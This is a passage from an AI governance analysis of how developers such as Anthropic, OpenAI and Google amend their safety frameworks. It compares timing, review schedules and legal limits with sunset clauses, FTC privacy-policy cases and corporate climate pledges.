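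In Cotra's simple model, doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than a doubling of research speed. An AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the methods for using that power. If better methods alone are to double the pace, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work alone brings a smaller gain. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times.

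Anthropic reached its conclusion by forecasting, which the RSP allows because the threshold covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". There is a good safety argument for forecasting, because results from finished models arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waited for proof could respond too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and its forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment.

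The announcement also may not trigger the duties readers would expect. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card (a published account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. But under the RSP, the duty to get a full outside review depends on whether a particular *model* crosses the threshold. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it hasn't built yet, perhaps none of its current models has crossed it. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead of competitors also covers models that it "will imminently develop", so that promise could apply sooner.

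Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The RSP requires the company to discuss crossed thresholds in its Risk Reports, and the next report wasn't due until some time between mid-November and mid-February. The public therefore learned of the decision from a securities filing, nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

This episode is partly evidence in Anthropic's favour. By 2 November at the latest, the company could foresee reaching the threshold, and its board could have approved yet another definition. Instead it declared the threshold met, under the harder test from July. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

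However, the declaration placed much lighter obligations on Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration. Before training or deploying a model that reached it, Anthropic would have needed, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model. Version 3.0 ended that requirement more than eight months before the company announced that it had met the threshold. An amendment made long before a threshold is met can therefore still greatly change what the developer must do when it is met.

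### Innocent and opportunistic explanations

The innocent explanation for a late amendment is that preparing a release exposes defects in the rules. Few people read a footnote about insiders closely until a security team has to comply with it. The new cut-off date for Risk Reports fits this explanation well, because people writing a long report discover that its subject keeps changing while they write.

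On the opportunistic explanation, the company notices that a rule will delay a valuable model and then looks for a reason, possibly a good one, to change the rule. Staff under pressure to release a model will search hard for flaws in the rules that delay it, and nobody has the same incentive to find rules that are too lax. A company acting in good faith could therefore still correct mostly the defects that cost it money.

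Both explanations predict an amendment shortly before a release, so we can't distinguish them by timing. Coincidence is also likely when releases are frequent. If a developer releases a model every six weeks and amends its framework on unrelated days, each amendment has a one-in-six chance of falling in the week before a release. Over eight amendments, the number Anthropic has made since 2023, the chance that at least one falls in such a week is about 77%.

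Mowshowitz expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He would still let developers loosen a rule when they have good evidence, since a company that could never loosen its rules would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made "in response to a pending event", and thinks developers should sometimes honour a rule they have come to consider foolish, even at a real disadvantage to themselves. This seems right for the insider footnote, because Anthropic would have lost some time but its later promises would have been easier to believe.

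Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and their general defence of amendments is that the documents have to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that version 3.0 had abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally, and chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The need for flexibility is a reasonable defence of the power to amend, but it doesn't explain why an amendment that loosens a rule should take effect on the day the public first sees it.

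Dated drafts would be better evidence of why a company amended its framework than how close the amendment came to a release. If staff proposed the insider exclusion in January 2025, before Anthropic knew whether Opus 4 would need the ASL-3 standard, opportunism would be a weak explanation for the change. It would be a much stronger one if the first draft appeared the day after a security review found that the company would miss the old standard. There is some evidence of this kind for version 3.0, because the person who led the rewrite says he had been pushing for it for about a year. That makes it less likely that Anthropic's difficulties with Claude Opus 4.6 in February prompted it.

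The papers that management gave the board would help too, particularly if they mentioned a release date or the cost of complying with the old rule. An outside auditor could check whether the company met the old rule on the day of the release. If Anthropic's controls in May 2025 already stopped most insiders, it gained nothing from the amendment when it released Opus 4.

Zhu found that most material changes to existing promises loosen or move them, so a looser rule just before a release isn't unusual in itself. It would take a comparison across many amendments to show whether developers loosen their rules more often just before releases than at other times, and Zhu's sample of framework versions is probably too small to detect a difference.

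## Scheduled reviews and unscheduled revisions

An amendment made just before a model release looks suspicious partly because the developer chose the date. A developer can decide when to reconsider its framework in roughly three ways:

- It can review the framework by a fixed date, such as the end of each year.
- It can review the framework when a particular event happens, such as a serious accident.
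- It can revise the framework whenever it sees fit.

A company can combine scheduled reviews with unscheduled revisions, but a duty to review its framework only requires it to check whether the rules still work. It may decide that they do and change nothing. A duty to revise requires it to fix the defects it finds. In April 2025 OpenAI knew that its Preparedness Framework had no safeguard standard for Critical models, and it still hadn't published one 16 months later, when it needed one for Astra. OpenAI would have learned nothing new from another review, but a duty to revise would have made it write the standard.

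### The yearly reviews required by law

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law. A developer that reviews its framework each year and decides not to change it has therefore complied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, overstates the requirement in stating that frameworks "must be updated at least once a year".

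The developer doesn't have to announce that it held the review, because it only has to publish material modifications. If a framework stays the same for two years, outsiders can't tell whether the developer reviewed it. The law also requires a framework to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but lets the developer choose the criteria.

These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Meta and Microsoft easily exceed the revenue threshold, so if they train models that large, they must hold a yearly review regardless of what they commit to in their frameworks. Microsoft previously committed to a discussion every six months but now commits to one at least every twelve, which is no more often than the legal minimum.

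The EU Code of Practice requires both scheduled and unscheduled reviews. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, a company must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. One example is a serious incident or near miss, involving the company's own model or a similar one, that suggests its models pose unacceptable risks. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, other developers that follow the Code may therefore have had to consider assessing their own frameworks early.

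The Code requires the company to assess whether its framework suits the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. The company must also list any breaches since the last assessment, explain them, and make a plan if it might breach the framework again. It must then update the framework as appropriate to keep it current and "at least state-of-the-art". This is closer to a duty to revise than anything in SB 53, though the company itself judges whether its framework has fallen behind.

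OpenAI promises to assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the dates when SB 53 and the Code took effect. For California, the first assessment is due around the start of January 2027. The legal department considers factors such as:

- changes in law or official guidance
- changes in what frontier models can do
- new safeguards
- incidents affecting the industry
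- new best practices and standards

It isn't clear whether these factors can bring an assessment forward or only guide one that is due anyway. This mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI had just suffered a major security incident and had a model with possibly Critical hacking ability. If the factors can bring an assessment forward, OpenAI should have begun one then; otherwise it could wait until the end of the year.

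Google writes in the overview of its framework that it will review the document "periodically". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't seem to have a separate framework for its legal duties, so the yearly legal review presumably applies to this one. The four versions that Google DeepMind lists came out 263, 230 and 207 days apart. These intervals are fairly regular and shorter than the law requires, but outsiders could only guess when the next version would appear. The latest version was the only one without a press release.

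### Anthropic's policy has no review date

SB 53's yearly review requirement presumably applies to Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, not to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The governance section of RSP version 3.4 sets no date for reviewing the policy itself. Anthropic lists proposing updates "as needed" among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company "has always had the ability to revise the RSP".

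This is a little surprising, because the RSP sets deadlines for other tasks. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and commission a compliance review about once a year. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed. But the compliance reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, not whether the policy needs changing.

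In version 2.1 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. It made such an upgrade less than two months later, for Claude Opus 4. Version 3.4 contains no equivalent promise.

Risk Reports partly make up for this. Anthropic listed recent changes to the RSP in its August 2026 report, apparently voluntarily, since the policy requires these reports to cover changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap but not to the RSP.

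Anthropic does have a yearly cycle for its Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) came out on 8 October, and the new rules took effect 35 days later, on 12 November. Customers may need time to change their products, so they have a stronger practical claim to notice than the general public does. Still, Anthropic evidently can run a yearly cycle with that much notice for a policy about the same fast-changing models.

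### Nine versions in 1,023 days

The intervals between versions of the RSP have varied from 27 days to more than a year.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Broad revision of thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
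| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Less protection against theft by insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | New definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More powers for the Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again; changes to Risk Reports |

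The first four intervals between versions of Anthropic's policy averaged 222 days. The last four, from version 3.0 to 3.4, averaged about 34 days and totaled 134. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 had been in force for 147 days with no further amendment, longer than the previous four intervals combined.

Some unscheduled revisions fixed problems quickly. Anthropic clarified what "doubling" meant within 37 days of publishing version 3.0. If the company had allowed itself only one revision a year, the ambiguity could have lasted until February 2027, well after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

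Three of the four amendments to Anthropic's framework after version 3.0 changed a capability threshold, and the threshold for automated AI research changed twice in 97 days. An outside evaluator who started checking Anthropic's progress against the April definition in June would have had to start again in July. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons, which now covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

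Anthropic was probably correcting a new text. A complete rewrite contains many sentences that nobody has yet had to apply, and the long pause since July suggests that Anthropic had found the most pressing problems by then. Similarly, Anthropic amended version 2.0 twice in seven months and then left it unchanged for nine. But corrections can be important, as the July change to the research threshold was.

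The number of versions is also a poor measure of how much a policy changes. The biggest change to the RSP, its rewrite as version 3.0, came after the policy had appeared stable for 286 days.

### What a fixed date would achieve

SB 53, the EU Code and OpenAI's framework each set yearly review as a minimum. A minimum helps prevent neglect, but neglect hasn't been the main problem at Anthropic. Even under a rule requiring a new version every year, the company would have missed the deadline only once, when version 2.0 came 26 days late. Such a rule also wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from loosening its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4.

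To remove suspicion about timing, a company would also have to limit when it can loosen its rules. Suppose Anthropic could loosen its rules only on 19 September, the anniversary of the first RSP, but tighten them at any time. It would have had to release Opus 4 under the old promise about insiders or admit that it couldn't keep that promise. It would also have had to publish the August 2026 Risk Report under the old research threshold. It could still have given the Trust new powers in April.

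The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended a similar arrangement for the Code itself. They wanted regular reviews, such as every two years, with input from independent experts and other interested groups. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. They argued that regular reviews would make the rules more predictable for AI companies. Regular reviews of the companies' own frameworks could benefit the public in the same way, since employees, researchers and trustees could prepare their criticisms before anyone had settled on a draft.

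The strongest objection to fixed dates is that mistakes would last longer. A company could make an exception for clarifications, but someone would have to decide what counts as a clarification. Anthropic called version 3.1 "mostly clarificatory", although that version also changed the baseline for the research threshold.

A scheduled review could also prompt a company to weaken promises that nobody was otherwise thinking about. GovAI feared that other developers would use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and a yearly review would give them a regular occasion to do so. This objection is weaker than it would otherwise be because companies can already weaken their frameworks at any time.

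Deadlines can also produce hurried work. According to the RSP's changelog, Anthropic gave up its three-month testing schedule because the schedule made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Staff reviewing a framework could similarly rush to confirm the old text because the year is ending.

If other companies time their reviews from the date SB 53 took effect, as OpenAI does, those reviews could also fall around the new year. Readers could then compare the new frameworks easily, but the few organisations able to assess them properly might not keep up. METR's review of one section of the August Risk Report took 12 weeks to appear.

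### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it. It is stronger than a duty to review, because doing nothing has a consequence. The US Congress put one in the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of the law's provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005.

The deadline forced Congress to return to the subject, but often in a hurry. In 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It kept renewing the other two, usually just before they expired. Between December 2005 and February 2011, it passed five extensions of a year or less.

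Congress made no major reform until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of these provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The provisions lapsed briefly that June, and Congress revived them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them.

Critics made little use of the opportunity the sunset clause gave them until they knew what the government was doing. A scheduled review of a safety framework would probably have the same limitation. Directors will tend to renew a rule if they know only that it is a year old. Seeing test results and reports of breaches would let them have a real argument about it.

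Congress's approach would be dangerous if an AI developer copied it directly. The government loses authority when a surveillance power expires, but a company would gain freedom when its safety framework expired, so executives who wanted to escape the rules would only have to wait. A developer could avoid this by putting the expiration date on amendments that loosen the framework, so that the stricter text returns after a year unless the board votes to renew the amendment.

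Under such a rule, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 would have expired in May 2026, and the directors would have had a year's experience with it when they voted on renewal. But Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, three months before that vote would have taken place. A developer can therefore easily escape a sunset on one amendment by rewriting the policy, unless the sunset carries over into any new version.

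## Retroactive privacy policy changes and the Federal Trade Commission

A company can rewrite any limit it puts in its own policy, including a sunset clause. But since 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has enforced an outside limit on changes to privacy policies. A company that collected personal data under one policy generally can't apply a looser policy to the same data unless the people concerned agree. This limit is the closest US precedent for restricting amendments to a safety framework, because companies also write and publish their own privacy policies and can edit them whenever they like.

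### Deception and unfairness

Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC has a separate test for each. Under the deception test, as restated by the FTC (2016), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material to their decisions about a product. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's point of view. The agency doesn't have to prove that the claim injured anyone, according to an outline for lawyers published by NYIPLA, a New York bar association.

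A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can be unfair even if the company misled no one.

The unfairness test matters for amendments because a company can replace a promise before breaking it. If the promise were still on its website, the company would plainly have misled people. Once the promise is replaced, the company can argue that its policy accurately describes what it now does. The FTC rejected that argument in a case about a company that taught children to read.

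### Gateway Learning

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" products to parents. In its 2001 privacy policy, it promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and not to give anyone information about children under 13. It also promised to notify customers of material changes to its practices and let them opt out.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), Gateway started renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories in April 2003, along with their children's gender and age range. Marketers used the data to send mail and make sales calls. On 20 June, Gateway posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' details, but it didn't tell customers about the change. It kept renting out data it had collected under the old policy until it suspended the rentals around 1 July.

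The FTC charged Gateway with deception for renting out customers' data after promising not to. It added a second deception charge because Gateway had promised to notify customers of changes to its privacy policy but only replaced the policy page. It also charged Gateway with unfairness for applying the new policy retroactively to data that customers had provided under the old one.

Only about eleven days of rentals took place under the new policy, and the injury was unwanted mail and phone calls. Gateway had earned $4,608 from all its rentals. The FTC nevertheless made this its first case over a material change to a privacy policy.

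Gateway settled. Under the terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), it had to give up the $4,608 and could not disclose data from before 20 June 2003 unless the customer opted in. It also needed opt-in consent to apply any later material change to data it already held. These terms were stricter than Gateway's original promise of an opt-out, under which a customer who missed the notice would have lost the old protection. The order was due to last 20 years.

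### Facebook and 1Health.io

Facebook announced its change, but the FTC considered the announcement deceptive. In November 2009, the company reclassified some user information, such as profile pictures and lists of friends, as publicly available. The next month it overrode the settings people had used to hide this information. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing anything in their profiles, according to the FTC's complaint in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*.

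Every user had to click through a notice in which Facebook promised "more control" and offered to keep their "Old Settings", but Facebook did not adequately explain that some of those settings would no longer work. The FTC alleged that the change had exposed users to unwelcome contact from strangers and could reveal their political views or sexual orientation to employers and governments.

The legal blog barnoldlaw (2011) reported that the FTC also called it unfair to apply the change to existing information without users' informed consent. Under the final order, Facebook had to give clear notice and get a user's "affirmative express consent" before sharing nonpublic information with outsiders in ways that materially exceeded the user's privacy settings. The FTC (2012) warned that breaking the order could cost up to $16,000 per violation per day.

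In 2023 the FTC brought a similar charge against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene. The agency alleged that 1Health had left health data unsecured and misled customers about deleting it. It also alleged that the company had retroactively changed its policy on sharing their data without adequate notice or consent. The law firm WilmerHale (2023) considered the charge that this change was unfair perhaps the most notable part of the case.

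1Health paid $75,000, which the FTC planned to use for customer refunds, according to The Record's *FTC settles with genetic testing firm accused of violating customer privacy*. The company also had to tell outside laboratories to destroy DNA samples they had kept for more than 180 days. The payment settled all the charges, so it doesn't show how seriously the agency took the policy change.

### Old data stays under the old promise

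In the FTC's announcement of the 1Health case (reposted on the website PogoWasRight), Samuel Levine, then the agency's head of consumer protection, said that the law prohibits companies from "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data". To apply such a change to old data, a company needs affirmative express consent, meaning that customers must actively agree.

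The rule lets companies amend their policies. Suppose one parent gave Gateway a phone number in May 2003 and another did so that August. Gateway could share the August number under its new policy unless the parent opted out, but it needed the May parent's consent to share the earlier number. A company that changes its policy this way has to keep the two sets of data apart, ask earlier customers for consent, or apply the stricter policy to everybody.

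In February 2024 the FTC published a warning to AI companies, *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024). Users are a convenient source of the data these companies want for training their models. The FTC wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using customers' data for training and to inform them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024). The news site VentureBeat thought the warning came late. The warning covered promises about data and did not address promises about dangerous models.

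The legal basis for the rule is also narrower than Levine's statement suggests. All three cases ended in settlements, so none produced a court ruling on whether the FTC was right about retroactive changes. Each order binds only the company that agreed to it. After the Gateway case, Visa asked whether the opt-in standard applied under a separate law on financial privacy, and the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not alter that law.

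### Is a safety framework a claim to consumers?

A developer could argue that it writes its framework for researchers, governments and its own staff rather than customers. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists the RSP among its voluntary commitments and invites feedback from "the AI community and policymakers", without mentioning customers. Gateway, by contrast, addressed its customers as "you" and headed its policy "Our Promise of Privacy". A developer could also argue that its framework contributes to public debate and so falls outside the FTC's 2016 policy statement, which covered only commercial speech.

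Hardly anyone reads privacy policies or safety frameworks, but the FTC still treated Gateway's privacy policy as a promise to every customer. A developer can also turn its framework into a sales claim by citing it in an advertisement or a pitch to a hospital. The FTC would have a much better case if the promise appeared in the company's marketing as well as in the framework.

The agency would need to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions, but not that any customer had bought a subscription because of it. Such an effect is more plausible for a bank choosing a supplier than for someone who wants help with emails. Messages from corporate buyers who asked about the framework before signing would be good evidence.

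The claim must also be misleading. If a developer sincerely promises to pause development and openly drops the promise two years later, the original promise wasn't a lie. The deception charges against Gateway would better fit a developer that breaks a promise still in its framework. OpenAI might have done this when it continued some training of Astra, if its instruction to halt applied. The charges would also better fit a developer that breaks its own rule about announcing amendments. If Anthropic published a new version of the RSP a week after it took effect, for example, it would have broken a promise about notice much as Gateway did.

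Google does not promise public notice of changes to its framework, so it could amend the framework without announcing it and break no promise. Deception law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less about how they will amend their frameworks.

The Facebook case suggests that a developer could also deceive people by describing an amendment badly. But most of the omissions Zhu found in developers' changelogs and announcements probably wouldn't count as deception, because the FTC would have to show that the missing information mattered to customers, as it did in the Facebook case, where users had an obvious reason to care who could see their lists of friends.

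### What would take the place of the old data?

The consent rule depends on a clear distinction between data a company already has and data it collects later. A safety framework has no such distinction, but one could be made between existing and later models, customers or staff.

Models are the easiest to assign a date to. If amendments applied only to models that a company started training afterwards, Claude Opus 4 would have stayed under Anthropic's earlier promise about theft by insiders. But the consent rule protects people who gave a company something on certain terms, and nobody gave Anthropic Opus 4 in exchange for that promise. The protection would also fade quickly, since developers replace their models often and could train each new one under looser rules. Protection for Gateway's customers could last longer, because they may have kept the same phone numbers for decades.

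Customers who signed up under the old framework are closer to the parents in the Gateway case, because they paid and some built products around the model. However, while a company can apply different privacy rules to different customers' data, it can't protect a model from theft for only some customers. It would have to keep the old safeguards for everybody until every earlier customer had agreed to the change or left.

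Staff may have given up the most. A researcher might have turned down other jobs to join Anthropic because it had promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe. When Anthropic reduced the promised access to full Risk Reports in July 2026, the change also applied to existing staff. However, someone who takes a job isn't acting as a consumer, so the FTC's consumer cases offer them little help, and their complaint would fit better under employment law.

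Customers are therefore the best match for the legal rule, but a cut-off based on models would be far easier to run.

### Injury to consumers or to the public

A finding of unfairness requires injury to consumers, but the people a safety framework protects may never have used the developer's product. If thieves stole a model and used it to attack a water system, the victims would be the people living nearby.

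In September 2026, a public interest law group tried to get around this difficulty by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), the group accused the company of an unfair business practice that "threatens serious harm on the public". The suit doesn't show that the FTC would accept harm to the public in place of harm to consumers.

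The rest of the unfairness test partly favours the FTC. Bystanders can't avoid the injury by choosing another chatbot, and the injury would be far more serious than Gateway's junk mail. But the FTC would have to show that the amendment made such an injury likely, and a developer could reply that a small change in the chance of a disaster isn't enough. The developer would also point to the benefits of releasing its model, and could argue, as Anthropic did for version 3.0 of the RSP, that the danger would remain even if it alone stopped.

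### Should the consent rule extend to safety frameworks?

The best argument for extending the rule to safety frameworks is that its reasoning is not limited to data. Gateway gained something valuable by making a promise, then tried to keep the gain and drop the promise. A developer can do the same if its framework attracts customers and talented staff. Warning people that the document may change is not much of a defense. Gateway's policy had a section headed "Will this policy change?", and the FTC still objected when the company applied the new text to old data.

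A developer could answer that consent works for privacy because each customer can decide about their own phone number, but nobody can consent for everyone a stolen model might harm. Requiring consent could also preserve bad rules. If every existing customer had needed to agree before Anthropic dropped the unworkable sixfold buffer in its first framework, one refusal could have kept it in place.

This objection seems decisive against requiring customers' consent, but it is much weaker against barring retroactive amendments, since a developer could leave an existing model under the old text without asking anyone's permission. The deception cases are even easier to apply, because they only require a company to keep its current promises and describe its changes honestly.

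### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using the same consumer protection powers to investigate AI developers. According to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official said on 30 September 2026 that the agency was examining potential dangers to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, and that it planned to demand information and testimony, including from METR. The agency had started the investigation in the summer.

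On 14 October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, as well as marketing materials and details of privacy policies, according to one unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

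Changes to safety frameworks are not on that list. A request about safeguarding practices could in principle cover old and new versions of a framework, and marketing materials could show whether a company used its framework to win customers. But no public report says that the FTC has asked either company why it amended its framework, or that the agency regards an amendment as a possible violation.

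On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies also received demands, though a spokesperson didn't name them. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before possible litigation, and they are not a finding that any company broke the law.

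On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That suit does not raise the hardest problem in applying consumer law to a safety framework, because the people OpenAI allegedly misled were users of its product.

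## Revised and abandoned corporate climate pledges

Climate pledges mostly protect people who gave the company nothing in return. In this respect they are closer to safety frameworks than the promises in the FTC's privacy cases, which companies made to customers in exchange for their data. Companies have also been setting and rewriting climate pledges for more than twenty years, so there is good evidence of what happens when a company weakens a costly voluntary promise.

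### BP drops a target without a vote

In 2020 the British oil company BP pledged to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. In 2022 it held an advisory shareholder vote on the climate plan containing this target, and more than 88% of votes supported the plan.

In February 2023, BP reduced the planned cut to 25%. Morningstar, an investment research firm, reported that BP had not put this decision to investors. That April, five UK pension schemes voted against re-electing BP's chair, Helge Lund, but few other shareholders joined them.

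BP abandoned the target altogether in February 2025, under chief executive Murray Auchincloss, and shifted investment from clean energy back to oil and gas. *Shareholders revolt against BP chair amid climate clash* (Speare-Cole, 2025) reported that some shareholders had pushed for this because BP's profits and share price lagged behind its rivals'. One of them, the investment firm Elliott, wanted BP to go further, according to World Oil's *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to board despite protest vote*.

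Shareholders didn't get a vote on BP's new strategy, so those who objected voted against its chair, Lund, instead. The Norwegian pension company KLP explained that BP had dropped significant climate targets "without seeking shareholder approval", according to a list of voting intentions published by the investor network PRI. On 17 April 2025, 24.28% of votes went against Lund. Opposition to BP's chair had not exceeded 10% in at least a decade, as Ambrose (2025) noted in *BP suffers investor rebellion at first AGM since climate strategy U-turn*.

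The protest vote against Lund had little effect on BP, because he had announced two weeks earlier that he would step down. It is also hard to interpret, since shareholders who thought BP was still spending too much on clean energy could have voted against him.

Under the UK's corporate governance code, a company must consult its shareholders if at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation, and must report back within six months. BP did this in July. *BP shareholders vote against Resolution 3 at AGM amid chair succession* (2025) reports that the consultation informed the choice of Lund's successor, Albert Manifold. The consultation did not lead BP to restore the production target.

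A year later, BP's board asked shareholders to remove two climate disclosure requirements. Shareholders had imposed them through earlier resolutions, so the board needed 75% of the votes to remove them. More than half of the votes were against the change, according to ESG Today's *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*.

BP's management could therefore abandon its promise to produce less oil but not its duty to publish information. This is good evidence that it matters who must approve a change. However, keeping the disclosures cost shareholders almost nothing, and they might not have defended the production target as firmly.

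### Shell asks shareholders afterwards

Shell held a shareholder vote when it weakened its targets. In March 2024 it changed its 2030 target for net carbon intensity from a 20% reduction to a reduction of 15–20%, relative to 2016. Net carbon intensity measures emissions per unit of energy sold, including customers' emissions. Shell also abandoned its 2035 target of a 45% reduction because it was unsure how fast the energy transition would happen, according to World Oil's *Shell’s updated energy transition strategy receives shareholder approval on reduced emissions targets*.

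Two months later, shareholders approved the revised strategy in an advisory vote. Shell's *Result of Annual General Meeting* (2024) gives 78.03% in favour and 21.97% against. The campaign group ACCR put the dissent at 26.7% by including shareholders who deliberately withheld their votes.

Turnout was about 60%, so the supporters held only about 47% of all Shell's shares, which wouldn't be enough to amend a Delaware charter.

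The dissent was large enough to trigger the UK's consultation rule. Shell said it would comply by continuing to talk to shareholders about "why we believe our strategy keeps us on the right path". That may satisfy the rule, but Shell sounds more like it is trying to persuade critics than to reconsider its strategy.

| Decision | Did shareholders vote on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BP's plan with a 40% production cut, 2022 | Yes | More than 88% in favour |
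| BP reduces the cut to 25%, 2023 | No | Small protest against the chair |
| BP abandons the cut, 2025 | No | 24.28% against the chair |
| BP proposes to end two disclosure requirements, 2026 | Yes, with 75% needed | More than half against |
| Shell's plan with the 2035 target, 2021 | Yes | Almost 89% in favour |
| Shell weakens its 2030 target and drops the 2035 one, 2024 | Yes | 78.03% in favour |

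Shell's vote gave critics a clear way to object and produced a count that other investors could interpret. But stockholders may not reliably defend a promise that costs them money. At BP, some of the pressure to weaken its climate pledge came from stockholders. At Anthropic, the co-founders could use their special share to win a similar vote even if every other stockholder objected.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

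Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with UN support in 2021 and jointly promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to Terra Daily.

After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, six large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Canadian and Japanese banks followed. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025).

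In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules by relaxing a commitment to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, according to illuminem, a sustainability news site. The Dutch bank Triodos left because of that vote, as its chief economist explained in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* (Stegeman, 2025). Two larger banks, HSBC and Barclays, had also left by late August despite the looser rules.

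On 27 August the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on replacing the membership organisation with public guidance. The members agreed, and on 3 October the alliance announced that it would stop operating immediately.

Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its safety framework by arguing that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. A joint promise seems to solve this problem only if members have much to lose by leaving. Banks could leave the alliance whenever they wanted, so it had to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with more. It loosened its rules and still lost members, both those that wanted stricter rules and those that wanted weaker ones.

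The closure didn't cancel the banks' individual targets, which each bank could keep or change on its own. A year later, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported that leading banks were scaling back their commitments and in some cases withdrawing them.

### Targets that disappear

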